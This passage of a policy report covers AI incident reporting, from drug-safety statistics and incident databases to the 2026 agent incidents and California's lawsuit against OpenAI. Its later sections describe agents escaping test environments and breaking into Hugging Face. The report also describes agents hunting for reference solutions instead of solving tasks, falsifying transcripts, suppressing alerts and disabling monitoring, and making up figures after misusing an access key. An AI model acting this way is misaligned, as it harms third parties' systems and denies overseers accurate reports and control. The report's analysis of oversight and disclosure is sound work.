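95% interval = e^(ln PRR ± 1.96 × √[(1 − a/(a+b))/a + (1 − c/(c+d))/c])

For model A the interval runs from 2.7 to 5.9. If the authority had only 75 reports on model A, three of them about self-harm, the PRR would still be 4, but the interval would run from 1.3 to 12.5.

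Even a narrow interval is weak evidence if someone has tested many combinations. An analyst who compared 20 models on 50 kinds of harm would calculate 1,000 ratios. If no model differed from the rest, about 25 of the intervals would still lie entirely above 1 by chance. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) point out in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* that online calculators produce such results in seconds, and that researchers can keep running comparisons until one looks worth publishing.

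### Why a PRR of 4 is not a fourfold risk

The PRR formula does not include the number of users, so model A's PRR is 4 whether it has 10 million users or 100 million. If the other models have 60 million users between them, the authority has received 0.1 self-harm reports per 100,000 of their users. With 10 million users, model A has a rate of 0.4 per 100,000, which is four times as high. With 100 million users, its rate is 0.04, which is less than half the rate for the others.

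The PRR can also change without any change in self-harm among model A's users. Suppose that 500 of the 960 other reports on model A concern one programming fault. If the developer had fixed that fault before anyone reported it, the authority would have 40 self-harm reports out of 500, and the PRR would double to 8 even though the model was safer.

A surge of reports on a competitor can have the opposite effect and hide a signal. If a lawsuit brought 180 more self-harm reports on model B, self-harm would make up 240 of the 6,180 reports on other models, and model A's PRR would fall to about 1. Drug safety experts call this masking. It is one reason Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading the absence of a signal as a sign of safety.

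Differences between users also affect the reports. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so a diabetes drug may receive reports of pancreatitis that it did not cause. If people in distress choose model A for company while programmers choose the others, model A will receive more reports of self-harm even if its answers are excellent.

The authority could compare model A only with other companion chatbots. That removes much of the difference between users, but it can hide a harm that all companion chatbots share. Cutroneo and colleagues describe this problem with cancer drugs. A signal of heart damage can disappear when a cancer drug is compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart. They recommend starting with all the reports and using narrower comparisons as a check.

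Tests of the method against better evidence have had mixed results. According to Loke and colleagues, one study compared 125 side effects of six drugs with systematic reviews and found only a weak correlation. Another found good agreement with observational studies for 15 pairs of drugs and reactions, but its researchers had chosen pairs for which the evidence was already strong.

Loke and colleagues then took 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs, published in articles from 2017 to 2021, and searched for later studies that had tested them. They found no study that confirmed any of the 56, and one that found no link between the suspected drugs and poor birth outcomes. The other 55 could still be real, because hardly anyone seems to have checked them, and regulators may have done work that they did not publish. An AI authority that published ratios without paying for follow-up studies would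 probably produce a similar list of unresolved suspicions.

The method works best for rare events that are usually caused by a drug, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms. It works poorly for heart attacks and cancer, which are common and have many causes. Among AI harms, bromide poisoning is a good candidate because it is so rare today that three reports naming the same chatbot would be hard to explain as coincidence. Suicide and fraud are poor candidates because both were common long before chatbots existed.

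### Underreporting and the missing denominator

Calculating a rate from a number of reports also requires the share of events that people report and the amount of use. If model A has 10 million users and people report 5 per cent of self-harm events, 40 reports mean 800 events, or 8 per 100,000 users. If people report 50 per cent, the same 40 reports mean 80 events, or 0.8 per 100,000.

In medicine, researchers have measured the share of adverse drug reactions that are reported by comparing reports with cases found through monitoring in hospitals and general practices. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median underreporting rate was 94 per cent. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which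 the skin peels away. Only 4 per cent of the 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

The same review describes much higher reporting rates in Australia. A study at one hospital found reports for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5 per cent of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. These rates would lead to very different conclusions about model A.

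| Share of events reported | Source of the share | Events implied by 40 reports | Rate per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis | 1,000 | 10 |
| 6% | Median of the 37 studies | 667 | 6.7 |
| 47.5% | Australian cases of anaphylaxis | 84 | 0.8 |
| 71.6% | Severe skin reactions at one Australian hospital | 56 | 0.6 |

The highest reporting rate is about 18 times the lowest, although both are for severe skin reactions to drugs. An analyst who applied a reporting rate from medicine to an AI model could therefore use the same reports to make the model look dangerous or safe, depending on the rate chosen.

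AI has no comparable measurements. An authority could start by asking a few hospitals to question every patient admitted after self-harm about chatbot use, and then counting how many of those cases had been reported to it. Developers could review a random sample of conversations for signs of harm, which would also cover users who never complain. Neither method would be cheap, and reviewing conversations would require strong privacy protection.

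Underreporting affects the PRR less than it affects a rate. If model A's users reported every kind of harm half as often, the authority would have 20 self-harm reports out of 500, and the PRR would still be 4. The PRR becomes misleading when the share of harms that users report differs by type of harm and by model, for example because only one developer offers a self-harm form.

The amount of use is easier to measure, but somebody has to choose the unit. Counting users treats a person who asks one question a month the same as one who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night. Hours of conversation would be a better denominator for rates of self-harm, and completed tasks might be better for an agent. If a model's weights are published, the number of people using it may be unknown.

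Reports under SB 53 would not support these calculations. Neither SB 53 nor the OECD's template requires a report to name the model, so an authority that received only the required fields could not fill in the first row of the PRR table. Cutroneo and colleagues also put small drug databases at 500 reports or more. Cal OES is unlikely to receive 500 reports of critical safety incidents in a year, and that many would indicate a problem even without a ratio. With so few reports, its staff should investigate each one. The PRR would be more useful in a broad voluntary system like the one NAIAC proposed.

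### Duplicates and publicity

One event can produce several reports. After a suicide, a parent, a doctor, a lawyer and the developer might each file one. If the 40 self-harm reports on model A describe only 25 people, and the other reports contain no duplicates, the true PRR is about 2.5. Drug databases also contain duplicates, and Cutroneo and colleagues note that there is no accepted best method for finding them. Software can compare dates and ages, but a person still has to read the reports that look alike.

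Publicity can have an even larger effect. After a manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in the same class. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists legal cases, regulatory action and social media among the other influences on reporting. If a widely covered lawsuit raised the number of self-harm reports on model A from 40 to 80 and changed nothing else, the PRR would rise from 4 to 7.7.

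The extra reports may be accurate. A family may learn only from the news that a chatbot could have played a part, and its report then corrects some of the earlier underreporting. An analyst can partly separate the two effects by calculating the ratio for each month. If it was already 4 before the lawsuit, publicity did not create the signal. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend this kind of check but add that recent studies have found publicity less of a problem than experts feared.

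### Judging the cause of a single case

Once a signal looks worth pursuing, someone has to read the individual reports. Reviewers of drug reactions look at the patient's history, the order of events and the test results. Cutroneo and colleagues mention epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's viewpoints, which include whether the exposure came before the harm, whether more exposure brought more harm, and whether a plausible mechanism exists. Reviewers have no gold standard, so careful experts can disagree.

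The bromide case provides very strong evidence that bromide made the man ill, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it. His blood contained more than 200 times the normal upper limit of bromide. The evidence for ChatGPT's role is his own account. He already wanted to remove chloride from his diet when he asked ChatGPT, and he might have found the same substitute through a search engine.

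Doctors can sometimes test whether a drug is causing harm by stopping it and seeing whether the patient recovers. This test is of little use when a chatbot gives one piece of bad advice, but it might help when a person's delusions grew over months of conversation. But people in that situation often stop using the chatbot because they enter hospital, where they also receive treatment, so a recovery does not show which change helped.

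Unlike doctors, AI investigators can repeat the same prompts hundreds of times without endangering anyone, provided they have the conversation and the exact version of the model. If the model recommended bromide without a warning in 300 of 1,000 runs, they would know that the answer was a regular fault, and the developer could check whether a repair had removed it. They still would not know what the man would have done after a better answer.

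The distinction between finding a fault in a model and proving that the fault caused harm matters most for suicide. Even with a log of a chatbot encouraging a user to die, investigators can rarely show that the user would otherwise have lived. The developer does not need to know this before changing the model, because encouraging suicide is a fault whether or not it caused the death.

Outside researchers will struggle to do such reviews. The FDA publishes the structured fields of drug reports but withholds the written narratives to protect patients, so researchers have to request them under freedom of information law. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so researchers can't use a records request to obtain them.

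### What the public databases count

Researchers who study AI incidents have mostly relied on public collections, which draw on the news. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, a report is usually a news article, and human editors group the articles about one event into an incident. The database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

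The AI Incident Database has no fixed definition of an incident. Its editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, because experts disagree about what counts as artificial intelligence and what counts as indirect harm. This flexibility lets them include new kinds of events, but an event they would have rejected in 2021 might qualify in 2026. Many entries also describe allegations, often with "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title.

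Atherton, who edits the collection, acknowledges that its contents depend heavily on where he looks. Of the 148 incidents he added between May and July 2026, about 15 concern the small country of Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos there had led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His searches are still valuable, since few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have learned of these events.

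The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. Its news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models classify events as incidents, hazards or irrelevant, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 14,857 incidents and hazards in mid-May 2026 and about 19,533 by the start of December.

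That total is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's, but the entries for 1 December show how broad the category is. They include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit. The language models classified both as hazards because harm could plausibly follow. That is a fair reading of the OECD's definition, but a count that includes such entries is a poor measure of how much harm has occurred.

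The list for the same day also contains a clear duplicate. One entry describes an attack on Canadian government networks. Another combines that attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and its explanation treats the test as harm that had already happened. Late news can also produce duplicates, because the software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a lawsuit filed six months after a death could be counted as a second incident.

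The third collection, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, sorts records from the AI Incident Database into ten types of harm and rates their severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This makes the most severe cases easier to find. Because the tracker reuses the database's records, it cannot confirm a trend found there, and adding the two totals would count the same events twice.

| Source | Latest count | What it includes | What it is likely to miss |
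|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident 1618 at the end of July 2026 | Harms and near harms that editors accept, mostly from the news | Private harms, and places and languages nobody has searched |
| OECD monitor | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | News events that language models classify as incidents or hazards | Anything that the news does not cover |
| MIT tracker | No separate collection of events | Records from the AI Incident Database, sorted by harm and severity | The same events as the AI Incident Database |
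| Developers' misuse reports | No common count | Cases that a developer detects and decides to publish | Accidents, undetected misuse and misuse of models run elsewhere |

All the collections depend on news coverage. The AI Incident Database has published a discussion of how political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can influence which incidents journalists cover. Journalists are more likely to report on a fake video of a prime minister than on a patient who feels ill for a week after receiving a slightly wrong answer about her medicine. The patient herself may never connect her illness to the answer.

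### Six ways in which AI causes harm

The databases are better evidence of how harm happens than of how often it happens. For the CSET study *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) began with more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database and traced the events that led from each system to the harm. She found six mechanisms, three of them intentional.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
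|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Forum users who imitated celebrities' voices to spread hatred |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker manipulates the system | Prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards |
| AI failures | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated disabled people's hours of home care |
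| Failures of human oversight | The people in charge do not correct the system | Reviewers who accepted a flawed voice check on an English test, after which Britain cancelled visas |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in an unsuitable setting | Starbucks software that gave staff unpredictable shifts |

The voice check is a good example of what case studies can reveal. The software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious, so everyone should have realised that it did not work. Two members of staff had to agree before rejecting a test, but they still rejected more than half of the flagged tests. Better software would have helped, and so would a supervisor who looked at the overall figures.

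Hoffmann then checked the six categories against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89. In 48 cases she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because outsiders could not identify the model involved. She proposes mandatory reporting with detailed information about the system. Naming the model in a report would often resolve this uncertainty, and would also show whether the developer of a general-purpose model or the maker of a malicious app should act.

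She describes AI failures as "by far the dominant cause of harm" in the sample. The sample supports this claim about the database but not about harm in general, since she warns that the news overrepresents striking events. Integration harm, such as a bad shift schedule, may be much more common than it appears in the records.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and she criticises policies that concentrate on the most advanced systems. Her cases show that simple systems can do serious damage, but they cannot establish that the correlation is weak, because she had no figures on how much people used each kind of system and simple systems have been in use for longer. Her study also predates the agent incidents of 2026. Her cases better support the conclusion that a reporting duty limited to frontier models will miss many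 harms, including most of those in the table.

Some harms would be missing from any collection of incidents because they develop gradually and can't be dated. Hoffmann mentions the energy AI consumes, the effect on education when students rely on it too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Surveys and long-term studies are better ways to find such harms.

### Developers' misuse reports

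Developers publish accounts of people who used their models for crime, espionage or propaganda. Hoffmann gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, which described how state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing and other deception. Developers can examine their own logs, so they can name the model and describe what the user asked for, which journalists usually cannot do.

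A developer finds only the misuse that its monitoring detects on its own service, so the cases it publishes are limited evidence of how much misuse occurs. If it publishes twice as many cases as last year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. A competitor that publishes nothing may have fewer criminals among its users or may not be looking for them.

Developers also choose which cases to publish, and catching foreign spies is better for a company's reputation than having a chatbot that gave bad medical advice. Misuse reports cover deliberate abuse by outsiders, so they would not include the bromide case even if a developer published every instance of misuse it found. Their descriptions of methods can help other companies recognise the same behaviour.

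Company reports also partly overlap with the public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded the case of the state-backed hackers as Incident 644. Publishing a case can therefore add to the public count, and a company keeps its own count down by not publishing.

### Do rising counts show rising harm?

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, calculated from the AI Incident Database that incident reports rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more reports in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Several changes could produce such an increase.

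If the use of AI tripled in a year while the chance of harm in each use halved, harmful events would rise by 50 per cent even though each use was safer. If use and harm stayed the same but journalists wrote about 50 per cent more of the cases, the database would show the same increase.

Changes in how editors work can have a similar effect. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and 148 in the following three months. The Kosovo search accounts for more than a third of that difference. The earlier figure isn't a neutral baseline either, because Atherton was also running concentrated searches of Balkan news in those months. Some incidents in the later batch happened years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the figures for past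 years continue to change, so even a comparison by date of occurrence is provisional.

The OECD tries to correct for growing interest in AI by dividing incidents and hazards by all AI news events. Its website reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This is a sensible way to study the media, but a falling share does not mean that AI is getting safer. If incidents rose by 50 per cent while stories about product launches and share prices caused all AI news to double, the share would drop by a quarter.

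The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, among them child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media, and identifies which have gained or lost coverage relative to the others. A theme that gains coverage may deserve closer study, much as a high PRR does. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and is still applying the new method to older entries, which is another reason to be cautious about long trends.

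Medicine had the same difficulty, even though its data were better. Between 1998 and 2005, the number of serious drug reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold, growing four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions, so increased drug use cannot explain most of the rise. Doctors may have become more willing to report, or the drugs and the patients taking them may have changed, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

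The total harm from AI has probably grown, because many more people use it and some of the harms hardly existed a few years ago. Hoffmann notes that incidents involving pornographic content surged after apps for making fake nude images became widely available, and that is hard to explain by press attention alone. The public databases cannot show whether a typical hour of use has become more dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to search the same sources with the same rules every year, estimate how many events go unreported, and obtain usage figures that only developers and deployers have.

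## How reporting worked in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed other cases in which their agents had entered computers or used websites without permission. SB 53 had been in force since January, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so both reporting regimes now had real incidents to deal with.

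### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit software weaknesses. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the investigators believe that the agents looked for the test's reference solutions instead of solving the problems. The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to this kind of test.

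Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it suspected an AI agent acting autonomously. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account. It also commissioned and published an independent report.

The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have learned of it much later, and any reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would have started later too.

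### What the two laws asked of OpenAI

OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach, according to Herbosch. The date is unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company, which has signed the EU Code, met the Code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

The AI Act may not have required that report. The breach apparently led to none of the four outcomes the Act lists, unless copied data counts as damaged property, so the duty to report depended on the Commission's view that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The Act also may not cover models that never reach the market, and OpenAI described the internal research model behind most of the breach as "not intended for public release".

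The case for reporting was stronger because agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. Indirect involvement is enough under the Act, so Herbosch argues that Sol's part brought the breach within it, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too because it was the main cause. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the duty depend on which models OpenAI happened to include in the test. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

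The case for requiring a report under California's SB 53 was weaker still. Nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the law's fourth category, deception of the developer, could plausibly apply. Herbosch notes that some of the agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity. The exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not have helped OpenAI, because this evaluation tested hacking ability.

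OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Its public statements suggest that the deception did. The company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI could answer that a break-in at an AI platform is far less serious than 50 deaths, and that falsified transcripts alone do not make such a disaster more likely. A court could accept either argument.

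It is also unclear whether the internal model was a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public information does not confirm whether the model's training passed SB 53's threshold. OpenAI may have reported the breach to Cal OES anyway, but such reports are not public, so outsiders cannot easily find out.

### Six incidents and their delays

The table compares the Hugging Face breach with five other incidents. Most of the dates come from the Associated Press. The RubyGems dates come from Herbosch and from a Reuters report, CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The delay runs from the event to its public disclosure, because most of the companies' discovery dates are unknown. Where only the month of an incident is known, the table gives the delay as a range or a maximum.

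| Incident | Date of event | Who discovered it | Public disclosure | Who else heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | AI Office, date unknown | 3 days to Hugging Face's notice and 8 to OpenAI's, from the last recorded activity |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems, a code registry | May | Third parties reported it publicly; OpenAI's own discovery date unknown | OpenAI acknowledged it by 16 September | AI Office knew, but had no formal report | At most 138 days |
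| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Australia's prime minister on 24 September | Australian government on 10 September; AI Office unknown | 84 days to the government, 98 to the public |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic, in a review of past tests | 30 July | The three organisations; authorities unknown | At most 120 days |
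| Google's model enters three companies during tests | May | Unknown | 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry | Unknown | 110 to 140 days |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | Unknown | 9 October | Unknown | 83 days |

These delays don't prove that any company missed a legal deadline, because the deadlines run from when the developer knew of the incident. The Medicare case shows why the missing discovery dates matter. The portal publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long.

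If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in June, it kept the news from the Australian government for most of those 84 days. If it discovered the breach in early September, it reported within days but took almost three months to notice that its agent had entered a government system. A strict deadline would help with late reporting but not with late detection, which calls for better monitoring.

A start-up called Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies' systems. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration that had given its model internet access. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. It is not clear whether the same issue caused Google's incidents, in which the model guessed one password and found other credentials in a public repository.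 Google confirmed its incidents seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

A body that received reports from all three developers could have seen that they used the same testing company, Irregular, and asked it which of its other clients were at risk. Irregular was in a good position to notice the connection itself, but neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting duty for AI models requires an outside tester to report.

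The police tip was a much smaller incident. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, so the event was arguably a near miss.

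### What the law required and what companies volunteered

None of the six incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so SB 53 probably did not require companies to report any incident unless it also involved deception that met the test for catastrophic risk. The companies' public disclosures were not reports under SB 53 or the AI Act, which require reports to an authority. It is harder to say what the EU required, and OpenAI's conduct in two cases followed no obvious rule.

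In May, AI agents uploaded hundreds of code packages to RubyGems, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv treats this as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The spokesperson's confirmation that no report had arrived does not establish that the law required one.

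The second case concerns DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI knew about the activity and chose not to make it public. It later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

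The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. OpenAI had therefore reported an episode that it did not regard as a security incident, but had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, in which its agents' packages tried to steal credentials. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the wiki report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after journalists had published the story. Herbosch suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, which is plausible but also the most charitable explanation.

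Companies voluntarily disclosed facts that no reporting duty had brought out. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a search that SB 53 did not require. It published the result nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to look. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of several US government bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had found no sign that the agents had compromised the sites.

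Other disclosures depended on outsiders. Reuters reports in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 28 September one such group, Transluce, told the Canadian government about apparently failed attempts in May and June to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had previously traced to the company's agents. Outside researchers can see what an agent does to a public website, but they usually need the developer's logs to identify whose agent it was.

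By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, without waiting for more reports. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), so a company that answers an information request might still argue that it never had to file a report.

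### OpenAI's rules for its own disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models. OpenAI defines misalignment broadly as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. In one of the reported cases, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and then made some up.

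Any employee can flag a case for OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, which investigate it and decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed timetable.

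These targets are much faster than OpenAI's earlier practice. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company discovered one of the six cases on 9 August, another on 9 July and others on 25 May. It therefore reported them 38, 69 and 114 days after discovery. Unlike the delays in the table above, these start when OpenAI learned of the cases.

The main weakness is that the third track has no deadline, even though it covers incidents that may require OpenAI to notify outsiders or carry out a wider safety review. The public could learn within a week or two that a model invented earnings figures, while an agent's entry into a government portal could go undisclosed indefinitely. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but OpenAI could publish a short notice first and the analysis later, an approach the EU Code already uses.

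The framework also lets OpenAI decide which cases to publish. The company says it will lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", but nobody outside it can check the cases it decides not to publish. OpenAI warns that the reports describe individual events and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. An annual count of the cases flagged, published and rejected would at least show how selective the reports are.

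OpenAI presents the framework as a first step towards common standards. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on proposals for how developers should report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Herbosch adds that OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. Shared criteria would make it harder for a company to call the same kind of event a security incident in one case and ordinary model behaviour in another, but a developer that helps write them also has an interest in which events count as incidents.

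### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and then subpoenaed OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court.

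The complaint says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had made roughly a third of them public. The court has not yet tested the claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An agent that reached the internet during an offline test and did nothing there might count as a loss of control.

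The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting law. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report a loss of control that hurt nobody, and no law required it to publish every case. The reported claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, not that it failed to report under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while telling the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight.

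The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Bonta's office says OpenAI gave the total but did not answer detailed questions about the incidents behind it. If that is true, even the state's attorney general had trouble getting the facts that a good incident report would contain.

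One of the complaint's more serious allegations is that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work and deceived the company in doing so, the incident would be a better candidate for SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face breach.

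OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, had notified the affected organisations and had strengthened its safeguards. He added that it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta support his point that other companies have the same problem, but they don't rebut the allegation about the missing incidents, which concerns how many incidents OpenAI itself disclosed.

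Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the nuisance. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to the company than that sum.

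NPR notes that the state's allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. This gives other developers a reason to publish less, but the state also uses OpenAI's unpublished incidents as evidence against the company. A clear legal duty to report incidents would make disclosure easier, because a company would no longer appear to be volunteering evidence against itself.

### Proposed repairs to SB 53

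In September, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that he asked how to extend companies' mandatory incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked about outside safety evaluators, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks and an emergency "kill switch".

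California published its recommendations on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, minimum standards set by the state, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model. The state could limit the use of AI to build more capable AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. The recommendations do not change any company's duties until the state adopts them in law.

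The Institute for Law & AI has drafted seven more specific amendments to SB 53. The table matches the main proposals to the problems the 2026 incidents exposed.

| Problem in 2026 | Proposed repair | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into other organisations but injured nobody | Require reports of events such as autonomous cyberattacks, whether or not harm follows | The institute in detail; the order and the state's recommendations in general terms |
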